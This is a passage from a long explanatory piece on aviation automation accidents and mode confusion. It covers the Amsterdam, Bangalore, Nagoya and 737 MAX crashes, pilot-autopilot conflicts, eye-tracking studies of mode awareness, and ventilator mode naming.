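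Twenty-four seconds later, at a height of about 460 feet, the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of a stall, went off. The first officer pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward, but the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. The levers were not fully forward until nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled with about 350 feet of height left, and Boeing's test data showed that recovery needed 500 to 800 feet. In simulator tests, the aircraft kept flying if the crew applied full thrust as soon as the stick shaker started.

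The crew knew that a radio altimeter was faulty. The safety pilot, a third pilot observing the first officer's training flight, mentioned it shortly after the thrust dropped, and the captain agreed. They did not know that the autothrottle depended on that altimeter, because the manuals they used in flight did not explain the connection. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that they could not have been expected to work out the danger from the fault, but it still criticized them for not watching the speed.

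### How Boeing had assessed the fault

Boeing knew this could happen. In 2004 its safety review board discussed two reports of the autothrottle going into retard mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet because of negative altimeter readings. The board concluded there was no safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to step in. The Dutch Safety Board disagreed and thought Boeing should at least have told pilots about the fault.

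In 2008, this generation of 737s flew almost 8 million hours, and Boeing received only 15 reports of false altimeter heights affecting the automatic flight system, two of which involved retard mode. But Boeing estimated that there were 456 cases that year of a wrong height with no failure warning. Pilots often did not report the fault, because engineers could not reproduce it on the ground or it did not recur on the next flight. Two crews had similar trouble shortly before the accident and did not report it.

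A rate per flight hour can also understate a danger that exists mostly during the approach. The Dutch Safety Board suggested that calculating the risk from the time spent in that phase could be useful instead. The board may also have judged Boeing too mildly. According to Wikipedia's *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951*, a 2020 *New York Times* investigation claimed that the Dutch report had left out or played down criticism of Boeing under pressure from the company and US officials.

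### Bangalore and two slow climbs

The A320 that crashed at Bangalore on 14 February 1990, killing 92 of the 146 people on board, had the same basic problem as Asiana 214. The aircraft was in idle open descent, another mode that controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. An Airbus briefing published by the FAA (2022) gives its speed as 114 knots at about 175 feet above the ground, 18 knots below its approach speed.

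Here too, the crew could have restored automatic speed control by switching off both flight directors, but they switched off only one. The pilot in the right-hand seat remarked that the other was still on. The Indian Court of Inquiry thought that one of the pilots had probably tried to switch it off and failed, and that this caused confusion. The FAA's *Indian Airlines Flt 605 A320 VT-EPN Accident Report* (2022) quotes the Court as finding that the pilots did not leave idle open descent even when they saw that the aircraft was in it.

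The altitude selected on the panel had opposite effects in the two accidents. At Bangalore the crew had not set the go-around altitude of 6,000 feet. According to the findings that the FAA (2022) also publishes, setting it would have prevented the aircraft from going into idle open descent, because that mode does not work below the selected altitude. At San Francisco the crew had set the go-around altitude correctly, so the aircraft climbed when the pilot wanted it to descend.

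The loss of speed can also be much slower. On 7 November 2014, a Virgin Australia 737 was climbing out of Adelaide when the captain switched the autopilot to level change, possibly to deal with turbulence. The crew meant to switch back to the stored climb profile but forgot. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Operational event involving a Boeing 737, VH-VUR, near Renmark, South Australia* (2015), at about 26,500 feet the autopilot switched, as it normally does, from holding a constant airspeed of 280 knots to holding a constant Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound. At that moment, 280 knots corresponded to Mach 0.69.

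As an aircraft climbs at a constant Mach number, its airspeed falls because the air gets thinner and colder. About eight minutes later, as the aircraft levelled off at 39,000 feet, the crew noticed that the speed was close to the minimum for safe manoeuvring, about 216 knots. The speed fell to 211 knots before they recovered. With the stored profile, the aircraft would have held 280 knots until about 32,000 feet and then Mach 0.77, which is about 240 knots at 39,000 feet.

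The ATSB's *Operational event involving a Boeing 737, VH-VUZ, near Launceston, Tasmania* (2014) describes an almost identical event at the same airline in January 2013. That crew had also forgotten to switch out of level change mode, and the speed dropped to 201 knots. The airline responded by requiring pilots to announce every change on the mode display. This was sensible, but it could do little for a crew who forgot to change modes, because the display then showed no new mode to announce.

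### Why the loss of speed is easy to miss

In the three accidents, the crew relied on the automation to hold the speed while the pilot or the autopilot held the path. These two jobs are physically linked. In nearly steady flight the wings must produce about as much lift as the aircraft weighs, and:

**lift = ½ × air density × airspeed² × wing area × lift coefficient**

The lift coefficient rises as the nose comes up, until the wing stalls. On the Turkish Airlines flight, the speed fell from 144 knots to about 107. The wing then needed a coefficient about 1.8 times as high to produce the same lift, so the autopilot kept raising the nose. This held the aircraft on the glide path but brought it closer to a stall. At about 400 feet on the Asiana flight, the instructor said they were on the glide path, when the speed was already three knots below the target and the engines were still at idle.

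Both crews also wanted to slow down at first, and the engines stay at idle whether the autothrottle is letting the aircraft slow down or has stopped controlling speed. Only the mode display directly showed which was happening, and a later section examines why crews so often miss it. On the Virgin Australia flights, by contrast, the autopilot never stopped holding a speed, but the Mach number it held was too low for the altitude the aircraft was climbing to.

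### Low-speed protection

One response is to warn the crew. The 777 already had a low-airspeed alert, but Boeing had designed it to prevent stalls in cruise, where an aircraft has plenty of height to recover. On the Asiana flight, the chime sounded at 124 feet, just as a successful go-around was becoming impossible. The NTSB therefore called for an alert that accounts for height and engine response time as well as speed.

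A rough calculation shows why height and speed need to be considered together. An aircraft can trade one for the other, and its total energy can be written as a height:

**energy height = height + speed² ÷ (2 × gravity)**

An aircraft that slows from 137 knots to 114 loses kinetic energy equivalent to about 250 feet of altitude. The Asiana aircraft had only half that height left when the chime sounded, so its pilots could not have recovered the speed by diving. They needed thrust, and the engines took more than six seconds to go from idle to near full power. An alert for landing has to sound early enough to allow for this delay and the crew's reaction time. If it sounds too early, though, it will go off on ordinary approaches and crews may learn to ignore it.

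At 126 knots, the frame around the airspeed in the 737 that crashed at Amsterdam changed colour and began to flash as a warning, but the pilots did not react. The Dutch Safety Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible warning and make it mandatory if it proved effective. By 2014 the Virgin Australia 737 had a spoken "airspeed low" alert, which would have sounded if the crew had let the speed drop further.

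Automatic thrust protection can act even when the crew has not noticed a problem. The A320's version, called alpha floor, applies full thrust when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gets too large. It activated at Bangalore, but too late. At San Francisco, the 777's wake-up function would have had more time to act if it had worked in hold mode. When a protection has exceptions, pilots who have seen it work may count on it in situations where it does not. The NTSB asked for a simpler design as well as better training. Boeing had earlier responded on the 787 by improving the manual, which helps only pilots who remember the exception under pressure.

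Some newer 737s had a more specific remedy for the Amsterdam fault. Their software compared the two radio altimeters and allowed retard mode only if they agreed to within 20 feet. Readings of minus 8 and nearly 2,000 feet would normally fail this test. When the altimeters disagree, the software can leave the thrust under speed control without determining which one is right.

Boeing put this comparison software into new aircraft from 2006, but no regulator made it mandatory. About 1,200 older 737s, including the one that crashed, could not use it because their autothrottles came from another manufacturer. Of the 52 aircraft that Turkish Airlines received in two series, only the last 12 came with the software. After the accident, Boeing began looking into a version for the older autothrottles. Tests for the Dutch investigation showed that the comparison did not always prevent an unwanted retard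 mode, and that some of the newer autothrottles acted on altimeter readings even when the altimeter had marked them as unusable.

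## When pilot and automation work against each other

When the first officer of the Turkish Airlines flight pushed the thrust levers forward, the autothrottle pulled them back to idle. A pilot and an automated system can also apply opposing controls at the aircraft's tail, where the conflict is harder to see. This happened on an Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya in 1994 and on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019.

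### Two surfaces that move the nose

An airliner's tail has two surfaces that raise or lower the nose. The control column moves the elevator, a hinged panel along the rear edge. The horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface in front of it, can also tilt. Pilots tilt it to trim the aircraft, or balance it so that they no longer have to push or pull on the column. They do this with a switch on the control wheel or by turning a wheel beside the seat. An autopilot trims automatically.

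Suppose a pilot pushes the column forward while the automation tilts the stabiliser to raise the nose. At first the two effects roughly cancel, and the aircraft may fly almost normally. The pilot can keep the nose from rising only while:

**nose-up effect of the stabiliser + nose-up effect of thrust ≤ largest nose-down effect of the elevator**

Once the elevator reaches its limit, pushing harder does nothing. Because the engines hang below the wings, adding power pitches the nose up. As the aircraft slows, the tail surfaces lose effect with the square of the airspeed, but thrust does not, so a sudden increase in power is most dangerous to a badly trimmed aircraft at low speed.

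### China Airlines 140

On the evening of 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand and accidentally triggered the go lever at about 1,070 feet. This small lever on the thrust levers starts a go-around. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) found that the design made this possible during normal use of the thrust levers. The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off above the glide path.

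The captain noticed at once and told the first officer to "disengage it". Thirteen seconds after the slip, somebody engaged both autopilots. The flight director was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots went into that mode too and commanded a climb, while the first officer, on the captain's instructions, was pushing the column to get back down to the glide path.

On this aircraft, a firm push on the column overpowered the autopilot's control of the elevator but did not disconnect the autopilot. The autopilot still controlled the stabiliser, which it tilted further and further nose-up to get the climb it was set to fly. The first officer pressed the trim switch three times, probably to relieve the load on the column, but the switch does not work while an autopilot is engaged.

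| Time | Event | Stabiliser, nose-up | Elevator, nose-down | Pitch | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:14:18 | Autopilots engaged | 5.3° | 3.5° | 5.3° | 145 |
| 11:14:37 | Stabiliser close to its limit | 12.3° | 8.5° | 3.5° | 138 |
| 11:14:49 | Autopilots disconnected | 12.3° | 9.9° | 5.5° | 129 |
| 11:15:03 | Captain takes over | 12.3° | 14.1° | 10.6° | 128 |
| 11:15:11 | Captain decides to go around | 12.3° | 14.1° | 21.5° | 135 |
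| 11:15:25 | Stall warning | 8.1° | 11.7° | 52.2° | 87 |

At 11:14:37 the aircraft's pitch looked harmless, although the first officer had already used more than half of the elevator's travel. Disconnecting the autopilots ended the conflict but left the stabiliser where it was, and the first officer said, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

Eight seconds after the disconnection, alpha floor applied full power. This automatic thrust protection had activated too late at Bangalore, but here it made things worse, because the extra thrust raised the nose of an aircraft that was slow and badly trimmed. The captain took over, pushed the column fully forward and briefly reduced thrust, then gave up on landing and added power again. The aircraft climbed steeply to about 1,730 feet, stalled and crashed beside the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

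The captain had read the mode display correctly and twice told the first officer that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The crew probably did not understand how to leave the mode or what the autopilot would do if they pushed against it. The manual did not make clear that a pilot had to select both a new vertical mode and a new lateral mode to leave go-around mode completely without disconnecting the autopilot. It also described overpowering the autopilot as a safety feature for malfunctions but warned pilots not to do it in normal operation, so a pilot who suspected a malfunction could not tell which advice applied.

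The captain may not have known that the autopilots were engaged. In comments printed with the report, the French accident investigation bureau argued that the first officer had probably engaged them without telling the captain, who seconds later was still giving instructions suited to manual flight. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission did not settle the question. It also considered that the captain might have known about the autopilots but believed, perhaps from experience on the Boeing 747, that a pilot could safely keep overpowering them.

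No alarm sounded when the stabiliser moved. Airbus had originally designed an audible warning of this movement that worked in both manual and automatic flight. The British regulator asked Airbus to make it sound less often during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it altogether whenever an autopilot was in command. In the dark cockpit, the only remaining signs of the movement were an indicator and a pair of turning wheels on the central console.

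### Three warnings and a modification

Crews had got into the same conflict three times before. In one case, in 1985, an A300 crew who apparently believed the autopilot was off pushed the control column forward against it until the stabiliser reached its limit. In another, at Helsinki in 1989, the captain of an A300 accidentally triggered the go-around lever and pushed the column forward to counter the climb. Both crews recovered.

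The third and worst incident happened on 11 February 1991, when an Airbus A310 of the German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow on autopilot and air traffic control told the crew to go around. The aircraft was light and climbed steeply, so the pilot pushed the column to lower the nose. The autopilot responded by trimming nose-up, until the elevator was 14 degrees nose-down and the stabiliser 12 degrees nose-up.

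As the aircraft neared its selected altitude, the autopilot switched from go-around to altitude capture. In that mode, unlike in go-around, a strong push could disconnect the autopilot, and it disconnected because the pilot was still pushing. The crew did not realise that it had disconnected or that the stabiliser was far out of position. With the engines at high power, the aircraft pitched up to 88 degrees, slowed to 30 knots and stalled. It stalled four times, climbing higher each time, before the crew reduced thrust and happened to operate the electric trim. Nobody was hurt.

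The autopilot disconnected so late that the pilot got back an aircraft already close to uncontrollable. If it had disconnected at the first strong push, the stabiliser would hardly have moved.

In 1988, after the first incident, Airbus changed the A300-600 so that a pilot could disconnect the autopilot by force, except in go-around mode and during the final part of an automatic landing. In June 1993 it offered airlines a modification that disconnected the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet if the pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force. Overpowering the autopilot's hold on the elevator took a push of roughly 20 kilograms, so a pilot pushing that hard on a modified aircraft would have disconnected the autopilot first. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the dangerous trim at Nagoya.

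China Airlines had received the bulletin nine months before the crash. Airbus had classed the change as "recommended" rather than "mandatory", so the airline decided to modify each flight control computer the next time it needed repair. None needed repair before the crash. The Commission criticised Airbus for acting slowly and for explaining the incidents poorly, and the French regulator for not requiring the change sooner.

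The French bureau disagreed, pointing out that the official investigations of the Helsinki and Moscow incidents had blamed the crews and recommended no change to the autopilot. It also argued that any pilot should know to disconnect automation that behaves unexpectedly and to trim away a heavy load on the column. The first officer's training record marked a demonstration of this misuse of the autopilot as completed. The captain's syllabus did not include it, and by some accounts the simulator where the captain trained could not reproduce it.

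Following the basic rule would have saved the aircraft, but by 1994 four crews had failed to do so, which is good evidence that training alone was not enough. After the crash the French regulator gave airlines two years to make the modification, and the FAA gave US operators 60 days.

The modification dealt only with cases where the pilot opposed the autopilot. Five months after Nagoya, an A310 approaching Paris pitched up to 59 degrees with its autopilot off. The thrust had risen after an automatic mode change, and the pilot had trimmed nose-up while pushing the column forward. This crew also recovered.

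### A function the pilots did not know about

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the automation moved the stabiliser while the pilot was flying by hand. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat higher and further forward. Near a stall, this made the column feel lighter than the rules allow (FAA, 2020). To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down, which made the column heavier to pull.

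MCAS could act whenever the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, so it was armed for much of the time pilots flew manually. No display showed that it was armed, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor (a vane on the side of the fuselage) at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight.

On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. Pilots pull back as they approach a stall, which is when MCAS had to work, so Boeing removed this safeguard for MCAS. *737 mcas failure is option* (2018), an article on the aviation blog Satcom Guru, pointed out that this would confuse a pilot who wasn't expecting it.

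The trim switches on the control wheel did stop MCAS, but only briefly. If the sensor reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, by the same amount and from wherever it now was. The error could therefore build up:

**total mistrim = number of activations × (MCAS movement − pilot's average correction)**

A pilot who fully corrected every movement could continue indefinitely. One who corrected only part of each would eventually run out of elevator.

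### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the captain's stick shaker warned of a stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automated flight control function, trimmed the aircraft nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it nose-up, and five seconds later MCAS trimmed it nose-down again.

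The crew then extended the flaps, which stopped MCAS for almost two minutes, but they apparently did not connect the two. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation until the last few, when their corrections were too small. All 189 people on board died.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. After several activations, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor driving the stabiliser, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They reported the speed and altitude warnings to an engineer after landing.

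Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring 737 MAX pilots to use the cutout switches in this situation and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used them, but only after the automation had activated twice, and with the aircraft still trimmed nose-down. One pilot had to keep pulling on the column. Thrust remained at the take-off setting and the speed kept rising, and higher speed makes the trim wheel harder to turn by hand.

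The recorder logged two short electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed nose-down again and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died. In later tests for the FAA, the forces on the trim wheel met the rules up to the maximum operating speed, but the Ethiopian aircraft was flying faster than that.

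### The four-second pilot

When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it assumed, according to ThePrint, that pilots would recognise the failure within one second and react within another three. Stopping a ten-second movement after four seconds leaves less than half of the full mistrim. The crew flying the day before the Lion Air crash took three minutes and 40 seconds to halt MCAS.

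Boeing also assumed that pilots would trim back to normal after each activation. An international review quoted in Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) found that Boeing therefore judged several false activations to be no worse than one. In the formula above, the pilot's correction would then always equal the MCAS movement.

Boeing based its hazard rating for MCAS on simulator tests that left out most of what the real crews faced. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and observed the pilots' response, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor, so there was no stick shaker and no speed or altitude warning. Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a simulator test in which, even without those distractions, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten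 seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic.

The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that the assumptions about how pilots would respond did not adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous warnings. The crews on all three flights reacted differently from what was assumed, and none began the correct procedure at the first activation. They did respond to the stabiliser's movement. The Ethiopian captain, for example, started trimming back about three seconds after it stopped. But this countered the movement without addressing its cause, and the assumed response required the crew to recognise a runaway stabiliser among warnings that suggested faulty speed readings. The NTSB stressed that it was not judging the pilots' actions.

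FAA guidance had allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear instructions on how to account for multiple warnings. The NTSB asked the FAA to require new assessments of the 737 MAX and other airliners, and to develop proper methods of testing how pilots respond. The FAA and industry had already called the existing methods unsatisfactory in a joint study in 2002. A later section covers the US law that followed the accidents and a 1996 FAA review that had raised related concerns.

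### The redesign

Boeing changed MCAS in three main ways, which the FAA approved in November 2020:

- **Two sensors:** MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- **One activation:** It moves the stabiliser once for each period of high readings and cannot act again until the readings have fallen. Using the trim switches no longer resets it.
- **Limited movement:** It stops while the pilot still has enough elevator to control the aircraft with the column alone.

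The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one, so the first change alone would have prevented both sequences. The other two protect against cases the first would miss, such as two sensors giving similar false readings. Boeing also added a check between the flight control computers, which can stop a false trim command that has another cause.

The FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This is better than assuming a more realistic reaction time, because some crews would be slower than even a generous estimate. The FAA still required new training and eight new or revised procedures.

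### Who should win

Disconnecting the automation when the pilot applies force is useful because people instinctively push or pull when an aircraft does something they don't want. After Nagoya, the NTSB asked for this on the A300 and A310 at every height and in every mode. But a pilot can disconnect an autopilot by accident, perhaps just before touchdown, or without noticing, as at Moscow. This design also suits an autopilot, whose job the pilot can take over, better than it suits MCAS. If pulling the column had switched MCAS off, MCAS could not have made the column heavier in the situation it was designed for.

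Limiting the authority of a function like that works better, because the pilot does not need to diagnose the fault or even know that the function exists. Boeing says its new limit on MCAS means that pilots can always override the system with the control column. But a limit has to allow for everything else that moves the nose. At Nagoya, a stabiliser limit that worked at low power might have failed once alpha floor applied full thrust, so the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission asked Airbus to review the two together.

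The third answer is to let the automation override the pilot. Since the A320, Airbus has built airliners whose computers normally keep the aircraft within certain limits, including a bank angle of 67 degrees and an angle of attack close to the stall, however far the pilot moves the stick. On Boeing's computer-controlled airliners, such as the 777, the controls get heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed it.

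The argument for Airbus's approach is that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the best climb available, without having to judge where the stall begins. With Boeing's approach, a frightened pilot may pull too far or not far enough. The argument for Boeing's approach is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and a pilot may need to overstress the aircraft to save it. The computers may also receive false data. In 2008, bad angle-of-attack data caused the flight control computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to pitch it down twice in cruise, injuring more than 100 people.

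The accidents in this section do not settle the argument, because neither the A300 nor the 737 MAX had limits of this kind. They also fit poorly with the two companies' reputations, since the Airbus let its pilot overpower the autopilot and the Boeing kept trimming against its pilots. Both crews could have stopped the automation, but not with the action that came naturally. At Nagoya the autopilot trimmed against the pilot's push as if it were a gust or other disturbance, and on the 737 MAX the trim switches paused the automatic trimming for only five seconds. Some patients have a similar problem with insulin pumps and enter false information to get the dose they want, as a later section describes.

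The 737 MAX accidents are evidence against letting automation override the pilot based on a single sensor. Airbus's airliners compare several sensors, which makes false activation much rarer, though it still happened on the Qantas aircraft, which had three. After some failures, Airbus's airliners also drop their protections, leaving the pilot with fewer limits and less help (covered in a later section).

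## Why displayed mode changes go unnoticed

In the minute before the crashes at San Francisco and Amsterdam, the mode display correctly showed that the autothrottle was no longer holding the selected speed, but neither crew acted on it. In simulator experiments, pilots have failed to look at a mode change, looked at it without taking it in, and read it correctly without knowing what the aircraft would do next.

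### What pilots look at

The main flight display shows the active modes along its top edge, and a change can be as small as three letters. When the pilot of a Boeing 747-400 enters a new cruising altitude, the autopilot can switch from "VNAV PTH" to "VNAV ALT". VNAV stands for vertical navigation, the group of modes that follow the stored climb and descent profile. In VNAV PTH the aircraft starts its descent by itself at the planned point, but in VNAV ALT it stays level unless the pilot takes an extra step. Boeing's displays draw a green box around a new mode for ten seconds, after which it looks the same as a mode that has been active for an hour.

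Sarter's *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (2024) reviewed 20 eye-tracking studies for the FAA. In one of them, Björklund and colleagues (2006) had 12 professional pilots fly from Amsterdam to London in a simulator with Boeing 737 displays. The modes changed 418 times, or about 35 times per one-hour flight. The pilots looked at the annunciation within ten seconds of 47 per cent of the changes, looked within another ten seconds for a further 13 per cent, and never checked the remaining 40 per cent.

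Björklund and colleagues found no significant difference in pilots' checking between the 247 mode changes that pilots made and the 171 that the automation made. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* summarises an explanation from Polson and Javaux (2001). When a pilot selects a mode, the thrust levers may move and other displays change. Pilots learn this pattern and use it as confirmation, often without reading the mode label. The habit is efficient, but it gives little protection when the wrong mode produces the pattern the pilot wants, as it did at first at San Francisco and Amsterdam.

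Having two pilots helps less than it would if each missed mode changes independently. In Björklund's study, the pilot flying checked 56 per cent of changes and the other pilot 65 per cent. With independent misses, both would miss about 15 per cent (0.44 × 0.35), but they could both miss as many as 35 per cent if they looked away at the same moments. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, a study of 17 Boeing 737 crews, found that both pilots' attention shifted in the same way when the autopilot was on, which suggests that they tend to miss the same changes.

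High workload also narrows what pilots look at. Sarter's review describes go-arounds that the French accident investigation bureau studied in 2013. In one, the pilot flying watched the vertical flight path for 22 seconds and drifted off the horizontal path. The other pilot was dealing with the flaps and missed the drift. In another, the pilot flying was busy entering values on the control panel and flew well above the target altitude of 2,500 feet, even though the co-pilot called out passing 3,000 feet.

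### Looking without noticing

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tested whether pilots who look at the mode annunciation notice what it shows. According to *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a 747-400 simulator. Three times, the experimenters changed the display to show a mode that made no sense at that point in the flight, but the aircraft's behaviour did not change.

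Between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at each false label, but only one pilot noticed that a label was wrong, and only once. The false labels were hard to catch because speed and altitude, which pilots mostly check, gave no sign of trouble. Relying on those checks is reasonable in ordinary flying, since a wrong mode usually affects the aircraft's behaviour eventually. But it is a poor way to catch a mode like "VNAV ALT", which has no visible effect until the aircraft fails to descend.

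The pilots spent only 2.5 per cent of their time looking at the annunciation, in glances that averaged 0.4 seconds, or about one glance every 16 seconds. If pilots had spaced their glances evenly, they would have seen nearly every change in Björklund's study within 20 seconds, so they probably cluster their glances around moments when they expect something to happen.

The glances may also be too short. Glances at other instruments on the same display averaged 0.6 seconds. In an earlier experiment, Diez and colleagues (2001) interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude and speed well, but although they knew that some mode was engaged, they often didn't know which one. They had tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the items they remembered. Sarter points out that short glances could also mean the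 labels are easy to read, but in that case the 747 pilots should have done better with the false labels.

### What pilots know about the modes

A pilot can read a mode label correctly and still not know how the aircraft will behave in that mode. Sarter and Woods tested this knowledge in 20 airline pilots, 14 of them experienced on the Boeing 737-300 and six finishing their training on it. Each flew for an hour in a training simulator while an instructor set tasks and asked questions. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 had trouble with each of seven less common tasks.

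One was the aborted take-off at 40 knots mentioned earlier. Below 64 knots, if the pilot pulls the thrust levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again. Above that speed it no longer moves them, and the display changes to show this. The 16 pilots who got it wrong did not disconnect the autothrottle. Only five of the 20 could name both labels that appear during the take-off run.

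Another question was how to leave approach mode once the autopilot was following the runway's radio signals. Three pilots knew all three ways to do this, and seven knew none. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work. If air traffic control had just told a pilot to turn away from another aircraft, this mistake could waste valuable time.

More flying does not reliably fill gaps in pilots' understanding of automation. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe (2017), in *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected actions by the automation. The share who answered completely and correctly ranged from 19 to 86 per cent across the scenarios, and fell as the automation became more complex. Pilots' success was unrelated to their flying experience or their experience with automation.

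Experience does help with routine slips. In Sarter and Woods's study, five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots at least once entered a new target and then forgot to engage a mode that would use it. Mumaw, who worked at Boeing, thought pilots learned a limited set of procedures without the underlying model they would need to reason about anything unfamiliar.

The logic behind a mode change can be hard to work out in flight. A VNAV descent path, for example, depends on a wind forecast. If an unexpected tailwind pushes the aircraft off the path, the autopilot first lets the speed rise, within limits. If the aircraft is still more than about 150 feet off, the autopilot stops following the path and holds a speed instead. The mode changes without any action by the pilot, because the actual wind differs from the forecast entered earlier.

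### How often it happens

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, analysed a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. The survey asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", so it counted all automation surprises, including those where the pilot knew the mode. The Brazilian survey asked 145 pilots specifically about mode confusion.

| | Dutch survey | Brazilian survey |
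|---|---|---|
| What it counted | Automation surprises | Mode confusions |
| Average per pilot per year | About 3 | About 2 |
| Pilot noticed it unaided | 89% | 81% |
| Other pilot pointed it out | 5% | 17% |
| Alert drew attention to it | 7% | 1% |

The Dutch estimate comes from *Automation surprise*, an earlier analysis of the same survey by de Boer and Hurts. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one per hundred flights. In 90 per cent of cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and one pilot reported damage.

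Both surveys leave out mode confusions that pilots never discovered, so the high percentages for unaided discovery do not show that pilots catch most of them. The Brazilian average is approximate because pilots chose ranges such as "one to three". A third of the pilots reported no confusions in the past year, and one pilot reported more than 20.

In 2013, an FAA-backed working group reviewed flight path management systems using accident and incident records, crew reports and other sources. It found that mode confusion errors were still occurring and that training had not eliminated them. Such records can show that a problem persists, but not how often it occurs per flight, because crews do not report every event.

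Vakil and colleagues (1995) classified 184 US incident reports as involving problems with mode awareness, and about 63 per cent of these concerned the vertical path and speed. In the Brazilian survey, 89 per cent of pilots said that the modes that control vertical path and speed were the most confusing, and the three they named most often were all forms of VNAV.

### Ventilators with different names for the same mode

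An airline pilot normally flies one type of aircraft at a time and can learn its mode labels, but hospital staff may use ventilators from several manufacturers, each with its own names for the modes. One common mode aims for a set volume of air by adjusting the pressure from breath to breath. It is called "PRVC" on Maquet's Servo-i, "AutoFlow" on Dräger's Evita 4 and "VC+" on the Puritan Bennett 840.

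Murias, Montanyà and colleagues (2016) point out in *Automatic detection of ventilatory modes during invasive mechanical ventilation* that the same name can also cover different modes. Optional features can turn one mode into what is effectively another. In volume control, a ventilator normally delivers a fixed amount of air with each breath. On Maquet's machines, an extra valve opens if the patient tries to breathe in faster than the machine allows. The patient is more comfortable but may receive more air than the doctor set, and the doctor may have chosen a low volume to protect the lungs.

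Murias and colleagues wrote software to identify a ventilator's mode from the pattern of pressure and airflow, partly because most ventilators do not transmit the mode to other equipment. The software was right 89 per cent of the time when checked against 486 bedside records from 73 patients. Many of its errors involved patients who were breathing very regularly, because modes that work differently can then produce almost the same pattern. The difference may only appear when the patient's breathing changes.

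This was a test of software, so it does not provide an error rate for doctors and nurses, who can read the ventilator's screen. But it suggests that staff who misunderstand an unfamiliar mode name cannot count on noticing the mistake from the patient's breathing. Misidentifying the mode can also lead to bad advice. For example, one measure of whether a ventilator is overstretching the lungs is valid only in volume control with a constant flow, and only if the patient is making no effort to breathe.

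### Is "loss of awareness" an explanation?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that much of the field's vocabulary only relabels what it is supposed to explain. Their main example was complacency, but the argument applies equally to mode confusion. An investigator sees that a crew did not respond to a mode change, calls this a loss of mode awareness, and then cites that loss as the reason they did not respond. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted explanations that break such labels down into specific, measurable processes and that evidence could prove wrong.

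Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can define and measure awareness, workload and trust separately from performance, and use them to predict it. The mode experiments support this reply. Researchers recorded where pilots looked, what they remembered and what they knew, instead of inferring from a bad outcome that something was missing. But the objection still applies to accident reports, because investigators rarely know where the pilots were looking. At Strasbourg, investigators could not tell whether the captain was confused about the mode or had set the wrong number.

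De Boer and Dekker concluded from the Dutch survey that complacency explains surprises less well than a theory in which pilots fit what they see into their existing picture of the situation until the mismatch becomes too large. After their last surprise, 59 per cent of pilots trusted the automation as much as before, and few blamed the surprise on too much trust or a loss of awareness.

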